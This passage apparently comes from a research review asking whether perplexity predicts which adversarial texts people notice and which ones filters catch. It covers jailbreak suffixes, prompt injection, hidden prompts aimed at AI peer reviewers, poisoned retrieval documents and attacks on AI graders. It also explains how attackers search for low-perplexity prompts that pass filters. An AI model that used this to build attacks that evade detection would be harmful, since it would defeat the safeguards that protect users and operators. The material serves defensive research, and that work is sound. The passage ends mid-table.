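Four fifths of the sentences in the main study were altered, but the raters didn't know that. In a smaller survey with 750 sentences, the researchers told people that altered sentences outnumbered real ones. People again found the originals least suspicious and the sentences altered by BAE or typing errors most suspicious, so Tonni and colleagues conclude that telling them this did not significantly change the results.

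The averages suggest that the warning made people more suspicious of all the sentences, and it apparently did not help them tell altered sentences from originals. Suspicion of the originals rose from 2.05 to 2.42, which is exactly the average for altered sentences in the main study. Suspicion of altered sentences rose less, to 2.64, so the gap narrowed from 0.37 to 0.22. A security team looking for attacks might similarly distrust many ordinary prompts, even though the team's suspicion would not change the prompts' perplexity.

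#### Similarity to the original

Attack papers often report how similar an altered text is to its original, on the assumption that small changes are hard to notice. Tonni and colleagues compared suspicion with eleven such measures, some based on counting shared words and others on using language models to compare meanings. The correlations ranged from −0.14 to 0.02, so even the best measure accounted for only about 2% of the variation in suspicion. This makes sense because the raters never saw the original. One absurd word can make a text suspicious while leaving it very similar to its source, and a complete rewrite can read well even if it shares little with the source.

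### A trained predictor of suspicion

Tonni and colleagues also trained a program to predict the ratings. It combined a language model that processed the sentence with a second model that used 322 numerical features. These included the share of words changed, word vectors (lists of numbers that represent how words are used), results from two grammar checkers, signals from existing attack detectors, and a suspicion score from GPT-4.

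The best version had a correlation of 0.515 with people's ratings, so it accounted for about 27% of the variation. Using only the text gave a correlation of 0.396, and using only the numerical features gave 0.456. Disagreement between raters probably explains much of the remaining variation. A real filter also couldn't use one of the features, the share of words changed, because calculating it requires the original text.

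Perplexity was not among the listed features, so the study doesn't show whether it would have helped. It would have been easy to compute perplexity for all 3,015 sentences and compare it with the ratings.

The predictor's correlation with the ratings was 0.50 for original texts and 0.49 for texts with typing errors, but only 0.22 for Alzantot and 0.15 for BAE. It was weakest for these last two attacks, which use language models and most closely resemble modern readable attacks.

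The researchers then trained predictors on the text alone, using one version at a time. The predictor trained on unaltered originals did best overall, with a correlation of 0.30, compared with 0.15 to 0.22 for those trained on a single attack. Part of what makes people suspicious is therefore present in ordinary writing. In the data of Morris and colleagues, five of the ten judges thought a computer had altered a genuine review that began "a formula family tearjerker told with a heavy irish brogue". Tonni and colleagues suggest that its unusual words made the judges suspicious.

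If unusual words make people suspicious, some unaltered texts will both have high perplexity and look altered to people. This would also be a problem for SLOR, because it removes the effect of word frequency, which may be part of what readers react to. One review is slight evidence, but researchers could check this with the existing ratings.

The researchers also made TextFooler reject changes that the predictor scored as suspicious. For 18 of 23 reviews, most judges found the new version more human than the old one. The predictor therefore captured something that matters to readers, even though its scores correlated only modestly with individual ratings. The result also shows that attackers could aim for low suspicion directly instead of relying on perplexity.

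### When a language model chooses the words

BAE is the most relevant of these attacks to the question of perplexity. It removes a word from a review and uses BERT, a language model trained to fill gaps in text, to find replacements that fit the surrounding words. If text with a high probability under a language model looks natural to people, BAE's replacements should stand out less than TextFooler's, which come from lists of similar words.

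The two large studies disagree about whether they do:

| | Originals suspected | TextFooler suspected | BAE suspected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dyrmishi and colleagues | 21% | 62% | 51% |
| Tonni and colleagues (scores of 4 or 5) | 17% | 21% | 35% |

If Tonni and colleagues are right, words that a language model rates as suitable can attract more suspicion than words chosen mainly for similarity. Ranking attacks from lowest to highest perplexity could then put the more suspicious one first. Dyrmishi and colleagues instead report that help from a language model makes altered text less suspicious, as a defender of perplexity would expect. Tonni and colleagues say they are not sure what caused the difference.

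Their own result has stronger statistical support. They had 603 scores for each attack, and BAE was also the most suspicious version in the smaller survey. Dyrmishi's comparison rests on 233 judgements of BAE and 192 of TextFooler. If we treat each judgement as independent, the difference is about 2.3 standard errors, compared with about 5.5 in the other study. But the stronger result comes from one collection of film reviews and may not apply to other texts, while Dyrmishi's team used three collections.

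BAE's output is also uneven. It had the most scores of 5 and the most disagreement between raters, so some of its changes were probably obvious while others went unnoticed. With such a mix, the average score can easily change depending on which texts are chosen.

Both studies found that readers suspected BAE's texts a little more than twice as often as the originals. Suggestions from a language model were therefore not enough to make altered text look untouched.

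The evidence from other attacks is inconclusive. Dyrmishi's team tested two more attacks that use models like BERT, and participants suspected 55.9% of the texts from one and 63.9% from the other. For three attacks that search for replacements by simpler methods, including TextFooler, the figure ranged from 61.5% to 65.5%. This suggests that using a language model makes the altered texts at most slightly less suspicious. Alzantot, which also uses a language model, was among the least suspicious attacks in Tonni's study, and an improved version of it was the least suspicious in Dyrmishi's. But the comparison favoured the improved version because it could change no more than 20% of the words.

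None of this directly tests perplexity, because neither study measured it. BERT uses the words on both sides of a gap, while the models that compute most perplexity values use only the words before it. An attack also keeps replacements because they fool the classifier, and these may not be the most probable words. BAE's texts could therefore have fairly high perplexity, in which case Tonni's ratings would not count against perplexity as a measure of naturalness.

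A replacement word can also fit the sentence but change its meaning. Dyrmishi's participants recognised the original sentiment in only 55.4% of BAE's texts, compared with 85.9% of TextFooler's. If an attack changes "The plot is gripping" to "The plot is missing", a reader who sees only the second sentence has no reason to suspect anything, but the attack has failed to keep the original meaning, which is usually one of its aims. This may help explain why BAE did relatively well in Dyrmishi's survey, though it makes Tonni's result more puzzling.

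### Names, inflections and foreign words

In a follow-up, *Some Odd Adversarial Perturbations and the Notion of Adversarial Closeness*, Tonni, Faustini and Dras (2025) looked for particular changes that readers find odd. They collected ratings for 1,800 customer reviews that TextFooler had altered. Raters saw each altered review beside its original, with the changed words highlighted, and scored how different the two were from 1 (very close) to 5 (very different).

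The researchers examined three kinds of change. In 100 reviews, the attack changed a name, as when "china", the country, became "porcelain". In 598, it used a form that did not fit the grammar of the original word, such as "technician" for "technical". In 22, it inserted a word from another language.

Changed names were the only feature with a significant effect, adding about 0.32 to the score (p = 0.003). The estimates for inflections and foreign words were both close to zero, but there were only 22 examples of foreign words, so their true effect could be nearly half a point in either direction. Together, the three features explained only 0.4% of the variation in scores.

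These scores measure how close a text is to its original, not how suspicious it looks. On film reviews, closeness and suspicion had a correlation of 0.58. In one customer review, the attack changed the name of a car-hire company from "alamo" to "lubbock". Anyone who compares the two versions can see that the name is different, but someone reading only the altered review would probably assume that Lubbock was a car-hire company.

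The researchers then blocked all three kinds of change and applied the new version of the attack to the 449 reviews with the worst scores. The scores improved for 247 of them. Some of this improvement would have happened anyway, because ratings vary and the researchers had picked the reviews that scored worst.

Changing a name might also have little effect on a text's perplexity, because a model may assign a very low probability to even the original name when it first appears, and the replacement may be just as improbable. A reader who knows the subject could notice the change immediately.

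### Typing errors

Misspellings seem to be a clear case of a change that should raise perplexity without making readers suspicious. A misspelled word usually breaks into unusual tokens with high surprisal, but readers see typing errors every day and can explain them as accidents. Morris and colleagues thought that a text with only a few misspellings might still pass as unmodified. Tonni and colleagues say the same of a review in which "graced" was misspelled as "gaced".

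The ratings only partly support this. In about 60% of ratings, people attributed the misspelled reviews to a human, giving them a 1 or 2. But 30% of ratings were 4 or 5, and the average of 2.55 was higher than the 2.24 for TextFooler's synonyms. Dyrmishi and colleagues left misspelling attacks out of their survey because they considered them easy for people to detect and for spelling checkers to reverse.

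The study's design probably made typing errors seem more suspicious. The instructions mentioned that a computer might have changed characters, which gave raters a reason to blame a computer for a typo. The attack could also damage up to half the words in a review, far more than most people would mistype. A single error in a long message is likely to be less suspicious than these results suggest, but it could still have a large effect on windowed perplexity.

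### Text that people do not see or read

People can also fail to notice an attack because they never read it. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) lists 18 research manuscripts that contained instructions to AI reviewers. Ten asked for a positive review, three for a recommendation to accept, and two for both. The other three outlined in detail what the review should say. According to *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026), the text was often white or microscopic.

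The instructions were in readable English, and anyone who saw one in a paper would know that it did not belong there. Readers missed them because of their colour or size, so the fact that they went unnoticed is not evidence that the wording looked natural. A string generated by a computer search would be just as invisible in white text. However, a filter that processes the extracted text also receives the hidden words, and its result depends entirely on the wording.

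Readers can also see manipulated text without suspecting that it was altered. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* describes an experiment in which rewriting papers, without changing their scientific content, raised AI reviewers' scores by an average of 0.45 points. To a human reader, the rewritten papers would just look well presented.

People can also leave visible text unread. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *The Obvious Invisible Threat*, gave 39 people tasks on websites where a privacy policy appeared before they could finish. The policy contained instructions aimed at AI agents that browse on a user's behalf, and wording that falsely justified collecting irrelevant personal data. All but one (97.4%) consented. Some may have seen the strange passage and clicked anyway, but most people presumably don't read privacy policies closely enough to notice such a passage.

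A test of naturalness has to make sure that people read the text. If they don't, they may miss alterations because of the page layout or because the document is dull, and detection would be equally low whatever the perplexity.

### From reviews to prompts

The suspicion studies used short English reviews, and most of the raters were paid participants with nothing at stake. Moderators deal with longer texts in many languages and formats, and they have to consider the consequences of being wrong. The raters also knew that some texts had been altered, whereas an office worker opening an email usually has no such warning.

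The question raters answered, whether a computer had altered a human-written text, may not carry over to jailbreaks either. For a semantic jailbreak that a person wrote from scratch, the correct answer is no, even if the prompt is obviously an attempt to manipulate a model. A moderator needs to ask what the text is meant to achieve, and may be suspicious of a perfectly written request because of its purpose.

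Apparently no one has published a study in which moderators read a mix of ordinary prompts and prompt injections and flag the ones that look wrong, and few studies of any kind have collected both human flags and perplexity for the same texts. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) searched a snapshot of public web pages for known patterns of injected text. Its count of injections is a lower bound because the search misses those with unfamiliar wording, which may include the most natural ones.

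The closest experiment with users concerns the results of an attack. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) had 303 people complete tasks with AI agents that the researchers had compromised. Five of the nine scenarios used indirect prompt injection, such as a hidden note in a job applicant's CV. Afterwards, the researchers asked participants whether they had noticed anything unusual or questionable in the agent's output.

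When the only warning was a disclaimer at the start, 8.6% of participants answered "yes" or "unsure". A reminder beside every response raised this to 20.0%, and an alert that interrupted the task raised it to 25.0%. Only 2.7% of participants correctly identified an attack. Every task contained an attack, so the study could not measure a false positive rate. Some participants who noticed something may have been reacting to an ordinary mistake by the agent.

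Many participants said they had been concentrating on the task, so their failure to notice the injected text is weak evidence of how natural it looked. In practice, attention may matter more than wording, because a user who delegates a job to an agent often has no reason to open the document that contains the injection.

Phishing emails are a better parallel for the text itself, because attackers write the whole email and people read it. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), participants found targeted phishing emails written by a language model significantly less suspicious than real-world examples. This fits the idea that fluent, probable text puts readers at ease, but the model also used details from the targets' public social media, which may have reassured people more than the style did.

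*Engineered Persuasion* (2026) asked people to explain their reactions to such emails, and many pointed to what the sender wanted. Of the clearly favourable or unfavourable comments about urgency, 52.4% described it as a sign that the email was genuine and 47.6% as a warning. Offers of rewards also increased both trust and suspicion, but trust more often. A demand for action within 48 hours therefore reassures some readers and alarms others, although its perplexity is the same for both.

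## Whether perplexity filters and people flag the same texts

Most studies measure either the perplexity of a text or how suspicious people find it. A few have measured both for the same kinds of text, and their results seem to conflict. In one, readers caught nearly every example of several attacks that a perplexity filter usually missed. In another, people's suspicion rose with perplexity.

### Expert readers and a windowed filter

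Some language models grade other models' answers, and an attacker may try to get an answer a higher grade than it deserves. Alazraki and colleagues tested six such attacks in *Reverse Engineering Human Preferences with Reinforcement Learning*. Their filter measured perplexity over ten-token windows, and they set its threshold so that the filter flagged at most 5% of untouched answers.

For the human test, 16 machine-learning experts read 400 answers together with the questions and labelled each answer "attacked" or "not attacked".

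| Change | Filter flagged | People flagged |
|---|---|---|
| None | at most 5% | 12% |
| Longer answer | 9% | 49% |
| Claim of popularity | 7% | 100% |
| Invented citation | 12% | 96% |
| Added refinement text | 34% | 95% |
| Universal phrase | 96% | 97% |
| Tuned preamble | 10% | 14% |

The filter and the experts both usually caught the universal phrase and usually missed the tuned preamble, but they disagreed about the other four attacks. Across all six, the rank correlation between the filter's detection rate and the experts' is only 0.03. Six attacks are too few for a reliable correlation, but the gaps between the two detection rates for the other four are far too large to be chance.

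The experts flagged 12% of untouched answers, more than the filter did, but this explains little of the difference in what they caught. If suspicion follows bell curves of equal width for attacked and untouched answers, experts who flagged only 5% of untouched answers would still have caught about 90% of the invented citations. Under the same assumption, a filter adjusted to flag 12% of untouched answers would have caught about 16% of the claims of popularity.

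If the 400 answers were spread evenly over the seven conditions, experts judged only about 57 of each kind, so the difference between 14% and 12% in the last and first rows is roughly one answer. Each answer went to only one expert, so we can't tell from the study whether two people would flag the same answer. Alazraki and colleagues report that detection rates hardly varied between experts, but each expert saw only three or four answers of each kind.

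### Fluent text in the wrong place

The claim of popularity was a sentence after the answer stating that a high percentage of people thought the answer deserved the best rating. Such a sentence is grammatical and easy to read, but it is strange to find at the end of an answer about an unrelated subject, and all the experts who saw one flagged it.

A perplexity filter has trouble detecting an out-of-place sentence. The first word may be very improbable, but the words after it follow normally from one another. Suppose the first token has a surprisal of 10 nats and the next nine average 2.5. The ten-token window then averages 3.25 nats, for a perplexity of about 26, compared with about 20 for ordinary text that averages 3 nats. A reader, however, can see that the whole sentence has nothing to do with the question.

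The filter should have caught the invented citations more easily, since surnames and book titles are hard to predict, but it caught only 12% of them. This may be because the test questions covered eight areas, including coding and mathematics. If untouched answers in those areas contain windows with very high perplexity, they raise the threshold for all answers, and a citation can fall below it.

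The refinement attack left two versions of the answer in the text, separated by a request to polish the first. A person would notice the leftover request and the duplicate answer at once. The filter caught about a third of these texts, a higher share than for any other fluent change.

These changes were also formulaic. Each expert read about 25 answers, so they could see the same kind of citation or claim several times and start to recognise it. A perplexity filter scores each answer separately, so this repetition doesn't affect its scores.

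The universal phrase was four fixed words added to the end of every answer. It is the only one of the six changes that resembles an optimised suffix and the only one the filter caught reliably.

#### What the experts knew

Before they started, the experts received written descriptions of all six attacks, including the format of the invented citations. Readers without these descriptions might well mistake an invented citation for an ordinary reference, so 96% is probably close to the most that any group of readers would catch. The filter did not use this information, so a fairer comparison would be between the experts and a simple program that searched for the known formats. Such a program might have done as well as the experts on the attacks with fixed formats.

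The descriptions helped less with the attack that made answers longer. The experts knew that it added sentences without new information, but they caught only half of the examples, presumably because chatbots often give wordy answers even when not attacked.

The tuned preamble is a different case because it is an extra set of instructions that the model reads before answering, not a change to the finished answer. The experts were therefore looking at ordinary model output. In a separate test, experts who did not know which answers came from an attack gave them an average quality rating of 6.24 out of 10, against 6.22 for untouched answers. Low perplexity and low suspicion did go together here, but the text contained little for the experts to notice.

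Nobody in the study rated the preambles themselves, which are its closest equivalent to adversarial prompts. Some preambles gave sensible advice on how to answer a question, while others repeated the same phrases or were meaningless strings of characters. The result for the preamble attack is therefore no evidence of whether a reviewer would have noticed the adversarial text.

### Planted documents

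Some AI systems answer questions by searching a collection of documents and passing the best matches to a language model. An attacker who can add a document to the collection may be able to change the answer. Qian (2026), in *SilentRetrieval*, compared harmless documents with documents from three such attacks, a new one and two older ones called PoisonedRAG and the Zhong attack.

Ten people with experience in language research rated 600 documents, 150 of each type, on scales from 1 to 5. A document counted as flagged if its combined suspicion rating was at least 4. Qian also ran a perplexity check that flagged any document with a perplexity above 50. The 95th percentile of perplexity for innocent documents was 48.6, so the check should flag just under 5% of them.

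| Documents | Average perplexity | Fluency | Suspicion | People flagged | Perplexity check flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Innocent | 28 | 4.52 | 1.42 | 7.3% | just under 5% |
| New attack | 32 | 4.03 | 1.94 | 14.7% | 8.7% |
| PoisonedRAG | 413 | 2.83 | 3.58 | 56.7% | 78.6% |
| Zhong attack | 847 | 1.87 | 4.24 | 83.3% | 94.2% |

The four types rank in the same order by perplexity, fluency and suspicion. This is the best direct evidence that perplexity can be used as a proxy for a reader's reaction, at least when the texts range from normal prose to near-gibberish. The perplexity check caught more documents than people did on the two older attacks, whereas people caught more than the check did on claims of popularity and invented citations.

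A smaller test gave similar results. Three volunteers who had edited Wikipedia judged whether 150 planted passages would survive a first review. They expected 78% of the passages from the new attack to survive, compared with 34% for PoisonedRAG and 12% for the Zhong attack. The test included no innocent passages, so it couldn't measure a false positive rate.

#### The two types with low perplexity

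The comparison between the first two rows of the table matters most, because attackers who care about stealth will usually produce text like that in the second row. The new attack keeps perplexity low, as it was designed to do. The average perplexity of its texts is only 4 points above that of innocent documents, whose standard deviation is 12.7.

People still flagged twice as many of these documents, 22 of 150 compared with 11 of 150. The difference falls just short of the usual standard for significance (p ≈ 0.064). A rough 95% interval for it runs from about zero to 14 percentage points, so the data fit both no real difference and a large one. A study would need around 300 documents of each type to settle the question.

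The lack of a significant difference is therefore poor evidence that the planted documents looked innocent. Qian likewise says that the study should not count as proof that people cannot tell the planted documents from the others.

The other ratings suggest that readers did notice something and found the planted documents less fluent than their perplexity would predict. Between innocent documents and the Zhong attack, log perplexity rises by 3.4 and the average fluency rating falls by 2.65. Between innocent documents and the new attack, log perplexity rises only 4% as much, but fluency falls 18% as much.

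The gap was even wider for plausibility, meaning whether a document seemed factual to a reader. The new attack's documents averaged 3.71, against 4.38 for innocent documents, and this difference is 32% of the whole fall. That makes sense because the planted documents had to support a false answer. A language model can predict a false claim as easily as a true one, but a reader who finds the claim unlikely may begin to distrust the document.

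The perplexities are also averages over much larger sets of documents than the 600 that people read. Qian doesn't report the perplexity of the rated documents, so we can't tell whether the 22 flagged documents from the new attack were the ones with the highest perplexity.

### Comparing prompts in pairs

Of these studies, only *How Toxic Can You Get?* had people judge the prompts themselves. It introduces EvoTox, a program that rewords questions to test whether a model will produce toxic replies. The study compared EvoTox's prompts with plain harmful questions from a standard collection, ready-made jailbreak templates, and prompts from AutoDAN, an automated attack.

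They trained a model on English novels to predict each word from the previous four, and used it to calculate perplexity. They chose this model because large language models also learn from code, slang and other languages, which could distort perplexity for ordinary English. EvoTox prompts had perplexities close to those of the plain questions and significantly lower than those of the templates or AutoDAN.

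The 81 assessors came from the researchers' personal and professional networks, and about three quarters read English at one of the two highest levels of the European scale. They all judged which prompt was more fluent in the same 60 pairs of prompts, ten for each pairing of the four types. The researchers turned the answers into scores from −1 to 1, where 0 means no preference. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more than by chance and 1 when they agree completely.

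| More fluent on average | Less fluent on average | Average preference | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain questions | EvoTox | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| EvoTox | Jailbreak templates | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| EvoTox | AutoDAN | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| Plain questions | Jailbreak templates | 0.63 | 0.25 |
| Plain questions | AutoDAN | 0.15 | 0.37 |
| Jailbreak templates | AutoDAN | 0.06 | 0.31 |

Human assessors ranked plain questions first, EvoTox second and the templates third, the same order as by perplexity. The researchers take this as support for measuring fluency by perplexity from an English-only model. There was no significant difference between how the assessors judged the templates and AutoDAN (p = 0.189).

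The table's results are inconsistent, which makes the ranking less secure. Plain questions beat the templates by 0.63 but beat AutoDAN by only 0.15, so AutoDAN should be much more fluent than the templates. Yet when people compared those two directly, they slightly preferred the templates. This is probably because each comparison used only ten pairs of prompts, and a different ten might have given a different result.

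For the same reason, the significance tests probably make the results look firmer than they are. They count all 810 answers to each comparison separately, although the answers concern only ten pairs. Having many people judge the same few prompts can show which of those prompts read better, but not which type of attack generally produces prompts that read better.

Agreement was slight or fair on all six comparisons. It rose when the researchers merged "much more fluent" with "slightly more fluent", and reached 0.69 for plain questions against AutoDAN. The average preference was still only 0.15 because people mostly agreed about which prompt in a pair was better, but that was the plain question in some pairs and the AutoDAN prompt in others. The answers had a standard deviation of 0.89, close to the maximum for a scale of this length, so many were at one extreme or the other.

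Prompts of the same type must therefore have varied widely in how well they read, so an average perplexity for AutoDAN would be a poor guide to any one of its prompts.

All four types of prompt were harmful or adversarial, and the assessors rated only fluency, so the results do not show which prompts would look suspicious.

### Why the results differ

| Study | Text that people judged | Question | Raters |
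|---|---|---|---|
| Alazraki and colleagues | Answers, shown with the question | Has someone attacked this? | Experts with descriptions of the attacks |
| Qian | Documents | How fluent, coherent, plausible and suspicious is it? | People with experience of language research |
| *How Toxic Can You Get?* | Pairs of prompts | Which is more fluent? | The researchers' contacts |

Much of the disagreement comes from the range of perplexity in each study. In Qian's table, average perplexity varies thirtyfold, and people's judgments match perplexity at the extremes. In the study of graded answers, the filter's low detection rates imply that most of the altered answers had no window with higher perplexity than those in ordinary answers. Only the universal phrase was outside that range, and the experts' judgment of it matched the filter's. Both studies therefore fit the view that perplexity separates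 gibberish from prose but is much less useful for predicting which prose will look wrong to people.

*EMPRA* (Bigdeli, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2024) found the same pattern with documents altered to rank higher in search results. Two annotators judged whether original documents and seven altered versions looked manipulated. The two versions with average perplexities above 100 looked unmanipulated in 42% and 47% of judgements. The other six types, including the originals, had average perplexities from 35 to 53 and looked unmanipulated in 50% to 64%. Among these six, lower perplexity did not make texts look less manipulated. GPT-4's rewrites had the highest perplexity of the six but looked unmanipulated most often (64%), while the originals had the lowest perplexity and tied for the lowest rate (50%).

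This evidence is noisy because the annotators thought that half of the genuine documents were manipulated, and for one attack they agreed no more often than chance would predict. Bigdeli and colleagues note that several altered versions looked less manipulated than the originals and see this as a strength of those attacks. It could equally mean that the annotators were mostly guessing.

Text from an automated search can also have low perplexity without being readable. *Adversarial Decoding* (Zhang, Zhang and Shmatikov, 2024) compares two filters on jailbreaks from an earlier search method that aims for low perplexity. To catch 80% of these jailbreaks, a perplexity filter would also have to flag 99% of ordinary prompts, while a filter using GPT-4o's readability ratings would have to flag only 5%. Those ratings come from a model rather than people, but the paper reports that human ratings agree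 with a similar score from another model.

The result also depends on what people are asked. Fluency is closest to what perplexity measures, and the results on prompts and planted documents are most favourable when people judge fluency. Experts looking for attacks can flag a sentence they would rate as perfectly fluent. In Qian's study, suspicion and fluency were linked, but the most suspicious documents there were also the least readable. Dyrmishi and colleagues found a similar link in altered reviews, where people suspected unclear texts much more often than clear ones.

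How much readers can notice beyond fluency depends on what they know. The experts who read the graded answers could compare each answer with its question to see which sentences did not belong, and they knew what attacks to expect. Someone who reads a planted document on its own has less to compare it with. A moderator is probably in between, having some experience of attacks but not knowing which ones the current messages contain.

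The studies also define a flag differently. Qian's combines several people's ratings, so a document that made only one reader very suspicious would usually pass. In the study of graded answers, a single expert's label was enough. A real review team might use either rule, and the single-label rule would tend to produce more flags for the same text.

### Evidence on individual prompts

These results all compare averages for types of text. A reviewer judges one prompt at a time, so the correlation between perplexity and human ratings across individual prompts would be more useful. Apparently no one has published this correlation for jailbreaks.

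One study, *PAPILLON* (2024), came close to testing whether perplexity filters and people flag the same texts. People rated the naturalness of 50 hand-written and 50 automatically generated jailbreak prompts, but the paper reports only average ratings and does not compare the ratings with perplexity.

Averages can make the relationship look much stronger than it is. Across Qian's four types, the correlation between log perplexity and the share of documents that people flagged is 0.99. If perplexity carried no information within a type, and every document had the average perplexity of its type, the correlation would be about 0.63 across all 600 documents and about 0.12 among the 300 with low perplexity. The true figures could be higher or lower, but the 0.99 doesn't rule out a correlation near zero among low-perplexity documents.

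A typo that most people would probably recognize as one can raise perplexity sharply. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) gives "This film is good" a GPT-2 perplexity of 137. Misspelling the last word as "goodd" raises it to 1,045, which is higher than the average for the planted documents that people flagged 83% of the time. The paper warns against using perplexity to judge whether people will notice an attack, but it did not ask anyone how the misspelled sentence looked. The sentence is also very short, which makes its perplexity unstable, and raters were sometimes suspicious of reviews with many typing errors.

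The EvoTox study may already have the data for a better test. All 81 assessors judged the same 60 pairs of prompts, so researchers could compare the difference in log perplexity within each pair with the average preference. Sixty pairs should be enough to detect a correlation of about 0.35. This comparison would answer the question for fluency, but testing whether people find the prompts suspicious would require new ratings, with ordinary prompts mixed in among the attacks.

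## What perplexity filters miss and what they wrongly flag

Even if low perplexity is a poor guide to what people notice, it could still predict whether a prompt will get past an automatic filter. This part of the proxy claim is the easiest to test, because researchers can run a filter on thousands of prompts and count its mistakes. Most tests since 2023 have found that perplexity filters catch gibberish, often miss attacks written in ordinary language, and flag too many harmless prompts to be the only defence.

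### Gibberish suffixes and human-written jailbreaks

Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, used GPT-2 to score 1,407 prompts from an automated suffix search. Nearly 90% had a perplexity above 1,000, and every prompt with a finished suffix scored above 200.

The exceptions were prompts that still contained the search's starting placeholder, a row of repeated punctuation marks. These had perplexities below 18 because a model easily predicts repetition. Alon and Kamfonas set them aside because they do not work as attacks, but anyone who read one would see that something was wrong.

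The comparison set contained about 175,000 innocent prompts from seven collections, including conversations with GPT-4, reading-comprehension questions and programming requests. Some had perplexities ten times as high as those of the attacks. These prompts were often single words or short phrases, and many contained code, mathematics, misspellings, unusual symbols or languages other than English. A reply such as "thanks" makes sense in a conversation, but a filter that scores it alone has no context to predict it from.

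Suffix attacks are usually longer than this, because they add a string to a complete request. Alon and Kamfonas therefore trained a classifier on two features, perplexity and length, and compared it with simple thresholds. They measured performance with F2, which resembles F1 but gives more weight to catching attacks than to avoiding false alarms:

| Filter | F2, all attacks | F2, without human-written attacks |
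|---|---|---|
| Perplexity above 400 | 83.3% | 87.0% |
| Perplexity above 1,000 | 87.2% | 91.6% |
| Perplexity and length | 94.2% | 99.1% |

These scores imply that the threshold of 400 flagged about 1% of the roughly 26,000 innocent prompts in the test set, while the classifier flagged only about one prompt. That is a large improvement, but the classifier had trained on prompts from the same collections and suffixes from the same search. It might have more trouble catching an attack that produced text of a different length.

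The classifier caught 355 of the 359 test prompts with finished suffixes and none of the 23 human-written jailbreaks. Those jailbreaks had perplexities in the same range as ordinary prompts, and Alon and Kamfonas said that their method did not work on them. With so few examples, the true detection rate for human-written jailbreaks could still be as high as about 12%.

A later replication obtained almost identical perplexities for the human-written prompts. It also found that averaging alone could explain why longer suffix attacks had lower perplexity, since the suffix counts for less of the average when the request is longer. As prompts approached 1,000 tokens, perplexity became steadily worse at separating working suffixes from the harmless placeholder. Length therefore helps the classifier partly by making up for information lost in averaging.

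### Attackers who know about the filter

Jain and colleagues compared a filter that scored the whole prompt with one that scored windows of ten tokens. They set each threshold at the highest perplexity in a collection of harmful requests without suffixes. Both filters caught at least 99% of ordinary suffix attacks on all five models.

The researchers next changed the automated search so that it also aimed for low perplexity. Nearly all the resulting prompts passed the whole-prompt filter, but only 20% passed the windowed one, and the suffixes had become about as ineffective as having no suffix. In a further test with suffixes of different lengths, 17% to 32% passed the windowed filter.

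Jain and colleagues concluded that the search could not satisfy both aims at once. They contrasted this with attacks on image classifiers, where attackers can adjust thousands of pixels by tiny amounts and have usually defeated detectors. Text gives attackers less freedom, because changing even one token can change the meaning of a sentence.

That conclusion now seems to apply only to the search methods of 2023. The prompts in *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion* have average perplexities well below the 90th percentile for ordinary user requests. When Boreiko and colleagues adapted a random search to their n-gram threat model, its average success rate fell by only seven percentage points.

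A perplexity filter with a fixed threshold accepts every text that scores below it, and the supply of ordinary language below any usable threshold is practically unlimited. Semantic jailbreaks show that some of this language works as an attack. An attacker who knows the target can therefore search for prompts that pass the filter and still work, and better search methods make these prompts easier to find.

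Keeping the scoring model secret makes the attacker's job harder, but perhaps not by much, because different models tend to assign similar probabilities to the same text. A defence can still help by forcing the attacker to use more computation. Jain and colleagues proposed judging defences partly on this basis, since text attacks already needed 100,000 to a million times as much computation as image attacks.

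### Attacks in ordinary language

#### Semantic jailbreaks

In August 2026, Pratap and colleagues published what looks like a much larger test of Alon and Kamfonas's warning about human-written prompts. They ran a windowed perplexity detector on 3,000 records of semantic jailbreaks, using five thresholds, and it flagged none of them. The attack succeeded in 346 of the records. A separate heuristic filtered another 803.

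The 3,000 records come from only 100 prompts, each paired with six models and five thresholds. A prompt that passes the strictest threshold also passes the other four, so the thresholds add no independent evidence. If we count only the 100 prompts, the result is compatible with a true detection rate of up to about 3%, which is still very low. The prompts came from more than 40 public sources, so they probably resemble what people share.

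The researchers define a semantic jailbreak partly by its ordinary perplexity, so the result mainly confirms that such prompts are easy to find and that some of them work. With no defence in place, four of the six models refused all 100 prompts, while one complied with 24 and another with 56, so the detector's failure to flag the prompts mattered mostly for those two models.

Pratap and colleagues conclude that no threshold could catch these attacks without also rejecting most innocent prompts. They may be right, but they did not run the detector on innocent prompts, so they could not measure the false positive rate at any threshold.

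#### Planted documents and the financial reversal

Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (April 2026), in *Beyond Explicit Refusals*, tested whether perplexity could detect planted documents. They used a language model to write documents that make a question-answering system give fluent but uninformative answers. They then compared the perplexity of these documents under Llama-2-7B with that of genuine passages on the same kinds of question. An AUC of 0.5 is chance level, and a higher value means that in a random pair of one planted document and one genuine passage, the planted document is more likely to have the higher perplexity.

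| Kind of question | AUC |
|---|---|
| General factual questions | 0.548 |
| Questions that need several steps of reasoning | 0.760 |
| Financial questions | 0.197 |

For general questions, the filter performed close to chance. It seemed to do better on multi-step questions, but if the perplexities of genuine and planted passages followed bell curves of equal width on a logarithmic scale, a threshold that flagged 1% of the genuine passages would catch only about 9% of the planted ones.

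The financial result is worse than chance because the genuine passage had higher perplexity than the planted one in about 80% of pairs. Under the same bell-curve assumption, a filter that caught half of the planted documents would also flag nearly 90% of the genuine ones. This is probably because people write about money with figures, abbreviations and jargon that are hard to predict, whereas a language model wrote the attack's documents in smooth, conventional wording.

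A defender could reverse the rule for financial text and flag documents with unusually low perplexity, but the reversed rule would do worse than chance on the other two collections. The defender would have to know in advance whether adversarial or ordinary documents have higher perplexity in each subject, and a new kind of attack could change that.

#### A filter set on real prompts

The most favourable recent evidence comes from *Diffusion Language Models for Perplexity-Aware Black-Box Attacks*, published in October 2026, which studies prompts that waste computing power by making a model produce extremely long answers. The new method finds such prompts in rough English, whereas an older method found strings of rare characters.

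The researchers calibrated a perplexity filter on 735 real user prompts. They measured perplexity per character because many models split a rare character into several tokens. The later tokens in such a group are easy to predict once the first has appeared, which can make a strange string look more ordinary than it is. They also ran the prompts through two guard models:

| Prompts | Perplexity filter set to 1% false positives | Perplexity filter set to 5% | Guard for harmful content | Guard for prompt injection |
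|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real user prompts | 1.1% | 5.0% | 3.4% | 0.5% |
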